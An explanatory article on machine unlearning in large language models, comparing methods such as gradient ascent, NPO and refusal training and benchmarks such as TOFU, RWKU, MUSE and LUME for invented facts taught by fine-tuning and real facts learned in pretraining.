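# Unlearning invented facts taught by fine-tuning and real facts learned in pretraining

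## What unlearning is and how its targets differ

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. Most current work concerns large language models. Interest in unlearning comes partly from European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Authors and publishers also object to models that reproduce their books, and developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the unwanted data and retraining the model from scratch would solve these problems, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to change the trained model.

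Unlearning is hard to test because few people know exactly what a model was trained on. Researchers often get around this by inventing people, fine-tuning the model on facts about them, and then trying to make it forget those facts. But the knowledge people want removed is mostly about real subjects, and the model learned it in pretraining. The two cases differ in whether the subject exists and when the model learned about it, and most tests change both at once.

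### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of web pages, books and code through the model in batches. After each batch, they adjust the weights by gradient descent, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A fact such as a novelist's birthplace gets into the weights because many documents mention it in many wordings, which also makes it hard to find all the text responsible.

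Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a raw model into an assistant. Unlearning researchers use it to teach a model facts that they can then try to remove. These facts are called injected knowledge, to distinguish them from the pretrained knowledge the model already had. Most unlearning methods are themselves fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

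Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction alongside them. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, give the formula. Where a layer used to multiply its input $x$ by a $d \times k$ matrix $W_0$, it now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two small ones have about 65,000 between them. Deleting the adapter brings the original model back exactly.

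The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects unlearning results. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tried to remove knowledge of famous people from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same method with both kinds of update. Full fine-tuning cut the model's score on the targets from 79.6 to 41.9 and its score on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 79.0. LoRA removed less of the target knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring facts, cutting the scores only to 61.3 and 85.3. A comparison between two unlearning experiments therefore means little if only one used LoRA.

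### The standard of success

The forget set is the collection of examples that an unlearning method receives as what to remove. The ideal result is a model that matches a reference model, meaning one trained in the same way but without the forget set. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, express this as a condition on every measure $m$ and every body of text $T$:

$$m(f_{\text{unlearned}}, T) \approx m(f_{\text{reference}}, T).$$

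Exact unlearning means training the reference model and using it in place of the old one. The methods in this field are approximate. They start from the model trained on all the data and try to make it behave similarly to the reference model, with less compute than retraining.

A model unlearned to match a reference model should not necessarily score zero on the forget set, because a model never trained on those facts can still guess partly correct answers. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions and answers about fictitious authors. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers already scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones, and fine-tuning raised that to 0.98. Perfect unlearning should bring the score back to near 0.36. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning too aggressively can defeat the purpose, since an abnormally high loss on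 a passage is itself a clue that the passage was in the training data.

For injected facts, producing the reference model takes little computation. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model on only the invented authors to be kept, and two graphics processors were enough for all their experiments. For pretrained facts, producing a reference model would require repeating the pretraining. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, conclude that a retrained model generally cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They adopt a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, had deliberately done without a reference model. They wanted replies as different as possible from the undesirable ones,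 and would accept strings of blank space. Tests on injected and pretrained facts therefore often apply different standards of success, aside from any difference in how hard the facts are to remove.

### The standard methods

Almost all of the methods below fit one template, which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss:

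$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ell_{\text{forget}}\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how heavily damage to the retain set counts against progress on the forget set. The model gives answer $y$ probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ after prompt $x$, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before unlearning. The losses $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the averages of the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, on the forget and retain sets.

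Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs training backwards on the forget set by minimising $-L_F$, so that each step changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_F,$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. It has no retain term, and it has no natural stopping point either, because the loss can rise for ever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the push on an example does not weaken once the model has forgotten it, so the weights keep moving and the model soon produces gibberish. Yao and colleagues saw the same thing when they used gradient ascent to remove harmful replies from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60 and the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches it gave nonsense or blank space instead,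 and it also gave nonsense to harmless questions.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so the loss becomes $-L_F + L_R$. KL minimisation also adds a retain term but compares the model with its former self:

$$-L_F + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\right)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The extra term therefore penalises any change in the model's next-token predictions on retained text, whether or not the original predictions were correct.

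Negative preference optimisation (NPO) repairs gradient ascent from the inside. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only the worse ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step for each example multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ shrinks and the multiplier goes to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the multiplier is about 0.54 once the log-probability of the answer has fallen by 10, and about 0.01 once it has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches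 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO as well.

Refusal training teaches the model a new answer without training directly against the old one. Its forget loss is the ordinary training loss with "I do not know", or a variant, as the reply to each question in the forget set. Maini and colleagues used 100 such variants together with the usual $L_R$.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while making a prediction. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the forget loss pushes one chosen layer's activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive nothing useful. RMU updates only that layer and the two before it. Like most of the other methods, it includes a term to protect what the model should keep.

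### The common measures

Answer probability is the most direct measure of whether a model has lost a fact. Maini and colleagues compute $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the probability of the whole correct answer $a$ given the question $q$, corrected for the answer's length in tokens, $|a|$. This measure detects traces of the fact that may not appear in the model's replies.

ROUGE-L compares a model's output with the correct answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the recall version divides its length by that of the correct answer. The score therefore rewards phrasing as well as fact. For example, one answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that repeated the sentence but replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8 for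 a wrong answer. Shared phrasing probably explains much of the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B scored on authors absent from its training data.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on how a model words its answer, and the format makes it harder for a refusal or an irrelevant reply to mask information the model still has. However, a model without that information will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance.

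These measures can give very different results for the same model. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, then used refusal training to suppress the answers to questions about them. When they gave a model the opening of a biography instead of a question, it still filled in the supposedly forgotten detail with a score of at least 98%, which a test using only questions would have missed.

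Unlearning can remove knowledge or abilities that the model should have kept, and this loss has to be measured separately. Researchers usually use general-ability tests, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and tests of reasoning, truthfulness and fluency. Damage tends to appear in facts closely related to the target, and these tests can miss it. If the target is Stephen King, for example, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. When Jin and colleagues applied NPO with full fine-tuning to the same Llama 3 model, its score on neighbouring facts like this fell from 90.7 to 72.6, while its MMLU score fell only from 65.7 to 64.8. A paper that reports only MMLU can therefore make a method look much more precise than it is.

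### Two differences that usually come together

A target can be real or invented by the researchers, and the model can have learned about it in pretraining or in fine-tuning, which makes four combinations. TOFU uses fine-tuning to teach models about invented authors. RWKU uses 200 famous people whom the models learned about in pretraining. MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, class it as a test of unlearning after fine-tuning. *Hubble* covers the fourth combination by inserting biographies of invented people into the pretraining data.

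| | Learned in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented subject** | TOFU, by Maini and colleagues: 200 authors who do not exist | Hubble, by Wei and colleagues: invented biographies |
| **Real subject** | MUSE, by Lee and colleagues: news articles and the Harry Potter books | RWKU, by Jin and colleagues: 200 famous people |

Qiu and colleagues sort 18 unlearning benchmarks for text models by content and by whether the test begins with fine-tuning. Six contain invented material, and all six begin by fine-tuning the model on it. Of the twelve with only real material, five begin with fine-tuning and seven do not. None of the 18 tests invented facts that the model learned in pretraining, because a model cannot already know a person whom a researcher has just invented. The researcher has to teach it, and fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining a model specially,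 for which the Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

It is therefore tempting to compare TOFU with RWKU, two well-known benchmarks about people, and to read the result as a comparison of fine-tuned with pretrained knowledge. But they sit at opposite corners of the table. If $h$ stands for how hard a target is to remove, the gap between them splits into two parts:

$$h_{\text{real, pre}} - h_{\text{invented, fine}} = \left(h_{\text{real, pre}} - h_{\text{real, fine}}\right) + \left(h_{\text{real, fine}} - h_{\text{invented, fine}}\right).$$

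The first bracket is the effect of the training stage on a real subject, and the second is the effect of the subject being real, with the stage held fixed. Comparing TOFU with RWKU gives only their sum. The whole gap could come from the stage, or it could come from a real celebrity being connected to films, spouses and cities that the model also knows about, while an invented author is connected to very little.

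TOFU and RWKU also differ in other ways. In TOFU, the unlearning method works on the same question-and-answer pairs that taught the model its facts. In RWKU, it receives only a person's name, and Jin and colleagues had the model write text about the person to serve as a forget set. RWKU's targets are also among the most famous people, living or dead, whereas the model learned about each TOFU author from twenty question-and-answer pairs. Adding MUSE or Hubble to the comparison does not solve this problem, because they differ from TOFU and RWKU in text length, choice of model and much else. A clean test would vary one factor within a single experiment and hold the rest constant.

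### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in the setting that people care about. Here, it depends on whether a method that removes invented, freshly taught facts would also remove what a real person asks a company to delete. The scores themselves might carry over. Even if they dropped, the best method on invented facts might still be the best on real ones, and the invented-fact test, which is easier to run, would then still be useful for choosing between methods.

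Several groups doubt that good unlearning results on synthetic or fine-tuned knowledge carry over to real knowledge from pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that they need not for models that take images as well as text, and that existing benchmarks may overrate current methods. Five of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks they list use synthetic targets taught by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025), one of the other three, more cautiously suggests that unlearning the two kinds of knowledge may differ significantly in difficulty.

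*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) also provides a small piece of evidence from inside a model. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise text that the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining. It then applied the probe to a string injected by fine-tuning. The probe scored 0.500, no better than chance, at every depth but one, where it scored 0.521. The model had certainly learned the string, so the two kinds of memory looked different by this measure. However, the test covered only one very small model and a handful of injected strings, and the difference does not establish which kind of memory is easier to erase.

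Maini and colleagues give a reasonable defence of invented targets. They expect erasure requests to come mainly from private individuals who appear in a few documents, perhaps a single Wikipedia article, and they doubt that it even makes sense for a model to forget a former president. On that view, an obscure invented author represents the typical applicant better than a film star does. This defence concerns how well known the subject is, not the stage of training at which the model learned about them. The applicants they describe are real, obscure people whom the model learned about in pretraining, and neither TOFU nor RWKU includes anyone like that.

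## How the two kinds of test are built

An early attempt to make a language model forget a subject targeted the Harry Potter novels, which the model had learned about in pretraining. The researchers could not say exactly what a successful result would look like, because nobody had trained the same model without the books. TOFU avoided this problem by using invented people, but it had to teach them to the model first. RWKU used real people and so gave up the comparison with a model that had never learned about them.

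### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the novels from Llama-2-7B. They found gradient ascent unpromising, because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to complete introductions. Lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend doesn't help much either, because the model then predicts "Hermione" instead.

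Instead, they trained the model to predict whatever a model without the books would have predicted, which they estimated in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which next words became more likely, since those words probably came from the novels. They also had GPT-4 help build a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded the original model's predictions on the altered text. Their training targets combined the two:

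$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{substituted}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{substituted}}\right).$$

Each $v$ is a list of the model's raw scores for every possible next token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula therefore penalises only the tokens that the extra training on the books made more likely. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5.

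The final fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the model's pretraining. On 300 prompts about the novels, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. A few answers still revealed knowledge of the books, such as naming Hogwarts when the prompt asked for famous fictional schools.

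The weakness of this experiment is how the researchers checked it. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama's training data, and they wrote their own prompts with GPT-4's help. They also had no reference model to show how much familiarity should remain. Lee and colleagues cite a later evaluation by Lynch and colleagues, in which unlearning reduced familiarity but left it higher than in a retrained model.

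Eldan and Russinovich also tried their method on Phi-1.5, a smaller model trained only on synthetic text. They had to add the books to its training data first, which makes this an early test on injected knowledge. They call the results on the two models qualitatively very similar but published only the Llama results, so the comparison is weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are equally easy to remove.

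### TOFU, step by step

Maini and colleagues built TOFU to know exactly where a model had learned the target facts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of invented authors, which risked bringing in knowledge the model already had. In a trial with 50 authors and a simple prompt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". For the final dataset, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a database of real books. GPT-4 then wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 authors, 4,000 in all. It used a separate profile for each author, with no deliberate connections between them.

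The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs for five passes, computing the loss only on the answers. The unlearning task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (the forget set), which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. An unlearning method can also use pairs about the other authors, but its computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining on everything else.

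The reference model for each size learns only about the remaining 198, 190 or 180 authors. Later researchers often don't have to train one themselves. For its tests on TOFU, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) used reference models that another group had already released.

Fine-tuning on TOFU leaves a model with a very strong memory of the answers' wording. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) repeated this step with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The model gave the correct answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.99, and its own replies had a ROUGE score of 0.98. It was much less reliable about the facts in those answers, picking a reworded correct answer over wrong ones only 65.5 percent of the time.

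TOFU measures how well a model keeps its other knowledge after unlearning, using three sets of questions increasingly distant from the target: the invented authors to be kept, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set, it records the answer probability, the ROUGE score and a version of the truth ratio, which the next part explains. The model's utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which a single low number can pull down sharply. If eight numbers were 0.9 and the ninth were 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.81 but the harmonic mean only 0.31.

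### Truth ratio and forget quality

The truth ratio compares how probable the model finds wrong answers and a right one. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a reworded correct answer and let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of five wrong answers in a similar format. Then

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

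The exponents correct for answer length, as before. Maini and colleagues use a reworded answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the reworded answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance".

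Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the reworded correct answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answers an average of 0.10, so the truth ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A reference model never trained on facts about Carmen Montenegro might give the correct answer 0.20 and the wrong ones an average of 0.18, for a ratio of 0.90. Unlearning should therefore raise the fine-tuned model's ratio to about 0.90, and raising it much higher would also be a failure.

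Forget quality applies this comparison to the whole forget set. It takes the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of the reference model, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two groups of numbers could have come from the same distribution. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $x$, and let $F_R(x)$ be the same share for the reference model. The test finds the largest gap between them:

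$$D = \max_x \left|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\right|.$$

The p-value is roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were really the same. With $N$ questions for each model, the formulas that Maini and colleagues give reduce to

$$p \approx 2e^{-ND^2},$$

with a maximum of 1. This p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from the reference model.

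Take a forget set with only five questions. The reference model's truth ratios are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the unlearned model's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.05. At $x = 0.5$, two of the unlearned model's five ratios lie at or below $x$ and none of the reference model's do, so the gap is 0.4. No other value of $x$ gives a larger one. The p-value is then about $2e^{-0.8}$, or 0.90, which looks like excellent forgetting. The same gap gives very different results on TOFU's actual forget sets:

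| Questions in the forget set | Forget quality when the largest gap is 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 5 (the example) | 0.90 |
| 40 (1 percent of TOFU) | 0.0033 |
| 200 (5 percent) | $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 400 (10 percent) | $3.2 \times 10^{-28}$ |

Forget quality depends on the number of questions as well as on how well the method worked, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. Maini and colleagues found a p-value of about $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$ on 400 questions for a model that had undergone no unlearning. Ma and colleagues removed one author at a time and so had only 20 questions for each test. Their model scored 0.03 before any unlearning, probably in large part because a test with so few questions is weak.

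The measure passes some basic checks. When Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained on 90, 95 and 99 percent of the authors, the p-values on forgotten authors ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, as expected for models that had never seen those authors. However, a model that produces gibberish can also score well, because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. The researchers therefore report forget quality together with utility, which is very low for such a model.

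Relying on one reworded answer causes a more serious problem. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Forget quality, which they report on a logarithmic scale where zero is a perfect match, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still repeated answers from the forget set word for word, and when they ran the test on the original answers instead of the reworded ones, the score was −31.05. A score of −5.03 still clearly fails TOFU's test by the usual standards of significance, but anyone using the score to track progress would have seen a large improvement where there was hardly any.

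Cho and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no fixed answers. They sample 100 replies to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference model, then calculate the probability each model assigns to the other's replies. By this measure, many unlearned models were further from the reference model after unlearning than before. TOFU's questions have a similar weakness, since they use the same wording in testing as in training. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for running several unlearning benchmarks, therefore adds reworded questions.

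None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 did well. On the smallest forget set, utility stayed fairly stable, but forget quality for Llama-2-7B never rose above 0.01. On the larger sets, some models reached high forget quality only after they had become useless, and some produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set. When gradient difference was used to remove 5 percent of the invented authors, scores fell sharply on both those authors and the remaining invented ones. Scores on real authors fell less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

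Newer methods have improved on these results. Lizzo and Heck still place the older methods below a forget-quality threshold of 0.1 but report better scores for recent ones. *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting on the 5 percent task with strong utility. Although some methods now pass TOFU, it is still one of the field's three dominant benchmarks, according to *K-Bench* (2026). The others are MUSE and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for building weapons and for cyberattacks.

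### RWKU, step by step

Jin and colleagues began with a public ranking of the most famous people of all time. They matched the names to Wikipedia pages and kept the 200 with the most page views. The model already knows these people, so there is no fine-tuning stage. The unlearning method gets only the person's name and a short description.

The test on real facts supplies no forget set, because handing over private or copyrighted text again could leak it, and because a company could seldom find every document that taught its model about a famous person. It also supplies no retain set, because a small sample can differ from the original training data and distort the result. Most methods need something to train on, so the model writes its own forget set.

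When a benchmark doesn't teach the facts by fine-tuning, its builders have to show that the model already knows them. Jin and colleagues first took descriptions of the 200 people from Wikipedia and measured how well Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 could continue them word for word, as well as the models' loss on them. All three models remembered these descriptions better than text from less popular pages or from new pages that they could not have seen in training. The researchers then had GPT-4 write questions from the Wikipedia pages and kept only those that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Finally, they checked the format and type of the questions by hand.

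That second filter applies to only one model. On the finished questions, the Llama 3 model used for unlearning scored 79.6 before unlearning, while the smaller Phi-3 scored 51.8. A low score for Phi-3 after unlearning therefore partly reflects facts it never learned or could not retrieve, so any comparison has to include the starting score.

RWKU has 13,131 questions, or probes, about the targets. Of these, 3,268 are sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in, and 2,879 are ordinary questions. The other 6,984 use nine styles of prompt to try to trick the model into revealing what it has supposedly forgotten. For example, a prompt may tell the model to play a historian, ask the question in French, offer several possible answers, or describe the person and ask for the name. RWKU scores all the replies with ROUGE-L recall.

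Another 11,379 probes test near neighbours. To choose the neighbours, Jin and colleagues followed the links on each target's Wikipedia page, then used popularity and GPT-4's judgement to select related subjects that don't belong entirely to the target, like the film actor in the Stephen King example. TOFU's nearest equivalent is its retain set, which covers other people of the same kind. RWKU's neighbours have real connections to the target, so they test more directly whether a method removes knowledge of the target without removing related knowledge.

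In the main experiments, Jin and colleagues removed one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. NPO with full fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods that changed Llama 3's weights. It cut the overall score on the targets from 79.6 to 26.2, but it also harmed neighbouring facts, as described earlier. Instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person lowered the target score further, to 12.8, but reduced the neighbour score from 90.7 to 55.7. The same instructions had a much smaller effect on Phi-3, lowering its target score from 51.8 to 36.0.

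Much of the apparent forgetting depended on how the researchers asked. Refusal training cut Llama 3's score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but could still complete a sentence with the missing fact. After gradient ascent, the score was 31.6 on ordinary questions and 46.7 on tricky ones.

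Removing several people at once was harder still. Jin and colleagues tried groups of 10 to 50, and gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30. NPO could not remove a whole group without damaging knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Refusal training remained stable, though the earlier results suggest that this may be because it hides the facts.

Results on RWKU are also hard to compare across papers because it has no standard forget set. *RepSelect* (2026) removes facts about the first ten people together, using 801 passages that come with the benchmark, and uses passages about the next ten people as a retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes facts about the same first ten people one at a time. It does not fine-tune its models on the facts beforehand because that would defeat the benchmark's purpose, even though it would give every model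 the same starting knowledge.

### Mixed designs

Some benchmarks combine real subjects with fine-tuning. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on both the texts to forget and the texts to retain, and a second, the reference model, on the retained texts only. For news, they randomly divided BBC articles published after August 2023 into forget and retain sets. For books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set comes from a fan-written encyclopedia about it. The book split resembles a real copyright request, in which a publisher might want the novels removed while the model keeps what others have written about them.

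Lee and colleagues chose starting models that had not been trained on the target text, so that fine-tuning would be its only source. Llama-2-7B came out before the news articles, and the pretraining data for ICLM-7B, the model they used for the books, did not include the novels. But a book's contents can still be in the pretraining data when the book itself is not, because similar material may appear on Wikipedia and social media, as Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LUME*.

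On questions about the forget set, the reference models scored 33.1 for the news and 28.9 for the books, while the models trained on everything scored 63.9 and 59.4. The news articles are newer than the model and still gave a higher reference score than the books, so the 28.9 doesn't show how much the model knew about Harry Potter beforehand. Much of both reference scores probably comes from partial word matches, as with the untrained models in TOFU, and some may come from retained texts that cover the same events. Using a reference model partly solves this problem, because the unlearned model only has to match its score, whatever the source of that score.

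MUSE also uses the reference model to measure privacy. An attacker may try to work out whether a passage was in the training data from the loss the model has on it. If $A$ is a standard measure of how well such an attack separates forget-set text from similar text the model never saw, the leakage is

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A score of zero is ideal. Large negative values mean that the method removed too little, and large positive values mean that it made the loss suspiciously high. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent came closest to zero of the eight methods tested, but it protected privacy by damaging the model so badly that its score on retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 0.

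Lee and colleagues also tested a version of the 2023 Harry Potter method. The model's score for continuing passages from the novels word for word fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the reference model's 14.3, but its score for questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. This shows that a model can lose the wording of a book and keep most of the facts. It is not quite a fair trial of the original method, because it used the further-trained copy of the model without the dictionary of substitutes, and Eldan and Russinovich had found the further-trained copy ineffective by itself.

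LUME puts invented and real people in the same benchmark. It has three tasks:

| Task | Documents | To forget | To retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented short stories | 393 | 199 | 194 |
| Invented biographies with private details | 405 | 203 | 202 |
| Real biographies from Wikipedia | 589 | 295 | 294 |

Ramakrishna and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to write the stories and the invented biographies. Each invented person has a date of birth, a telephone number, an email address, a home address and a Social Security number from a range that the US government never issues. The real biographies come from the public training data of OLMo, the model that the researchers then fine-tuned on all three tasks. They built the benchmark for a public competition, which *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes.

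LUME controls some of the differences between TOFU and RWKU. One model is fine-tuned on real and invented people in the same run, and it has completely memorised the material for every task before unlearning begins. But the real biographies were also in OLMo's pretraining data, while the invented ones appeared only in fine-tuning. The documents also differ in content. A random telephone number is a different kind of fact from a politician's career, and it has no connection with anything else the model has learned. Ramakrishna and colleagues noticed that the tasks differed in difficulty, which the next section discusses.

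This double exposure would also complicate a reference model for LUME. If someone fine-tuned OLMo on the retain set alone, the resulting model would have had no training on the invented people to be forgotten, but its pretraining would still have included the real biographies. For the real people, it would therefore be a reference for undoing the fine-tuning, but not for how a model behaves with no training on them at all. Ramakrishna and colleagues used no such model and looked instead for low scores on the forget set and high scores elsewhere.

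RESTOR, another mixed design, teaches the model false facts about well-known real people. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as removing the false facts and bringing back the true ones that the model held before, so success means recovering pretrained knowledge instead of losing it.

### What each design provides

| | How the model learned the target | Forget text supplied | Reference model |
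|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fine-tuning | The exact training pairs | Yes |
| MUSE | Fine-tuning | The exact training text | Yes |
| LUME | Fine-tuning, plus pretraining for the real biographies | The exact fine-tuning documents | Not used |
| RWKU | Pretraining | None | No |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | Pretraining | The novels and synthetic text about them | No |

With injected facts, researchers can choose how often each fact appears in the training data, and they have a complete list of what the model should forget. They also have the model from before it learned the facts, which is the public model they started with.

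Building a reference model for pretrained facts means repeating the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute, but researchers can get around this by using small models. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trained one billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and all seven Harry Potter books, and another of the same size on the web text alone. The second is a true reference model for real books learned in pretraining. However, the training data came to only 3.8 billion tokens. The web text may also discuss Harry Potter, so this reference shows the effect of removing the books, not the whole subject.

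The difference between removing documents and removing a subject also affects what the benchmarks measure. Rezaei and colleagues distinguish between behaving as if certain training data had never existed, which TOFU tests, and producing nothing about a given concept, which RWKU tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", makes a similar distinction. It accepts that TOFU and MUSE compare models with a retrained reference, but classes RWKU as a test of how well a method suppresses knowledge. Under the paper's definition, a good score on RWKU would not establish that unlearning had taken place. People who want their details removed from a chatbot may care more about whether it still reveals them, and RWKU's tricky questions test that more thoroughly than TOFU does.

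Having the complete list of target facts may matter as much as having the reference model. Ma and colleagues tested this on TOFU by withholding the list. They had the fine-tuned model write its own questions and answers about an author, kept 20 pairs that it consistently confirmed, and used those as the forget set, a method similar to RWKU's for real people. With the original pairs, NPO plus a retain term reduced the average probability of the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.03. With the model's own pairs, the probability fell only to 0.51, and forget quality was 0.09 instead of 0.53. Replacing some of the model's pairs with original ones raised forget quality for most methods. All the facts were injected, so the difference came entirely from the forget set.

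For pretrained knowledge, text written by a model has worked better. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 with Wikipedia descriptions and with the model's own passages. The target scores were almost the same, 41.4 and 41.9, but the neighbour score was 68.1 with Wikipedia and 79.0 with the model's own text. However, with the self-written passages, the model's loss on other text about the target barely changed, so someone could still use it to tell that the model had seen that text in training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had GPT-4o-mini write textbook-style chapters about Harry Potter for readers at four levels, from primary school to doctorate. Sentences from these chapters gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than excerpts from the novels.

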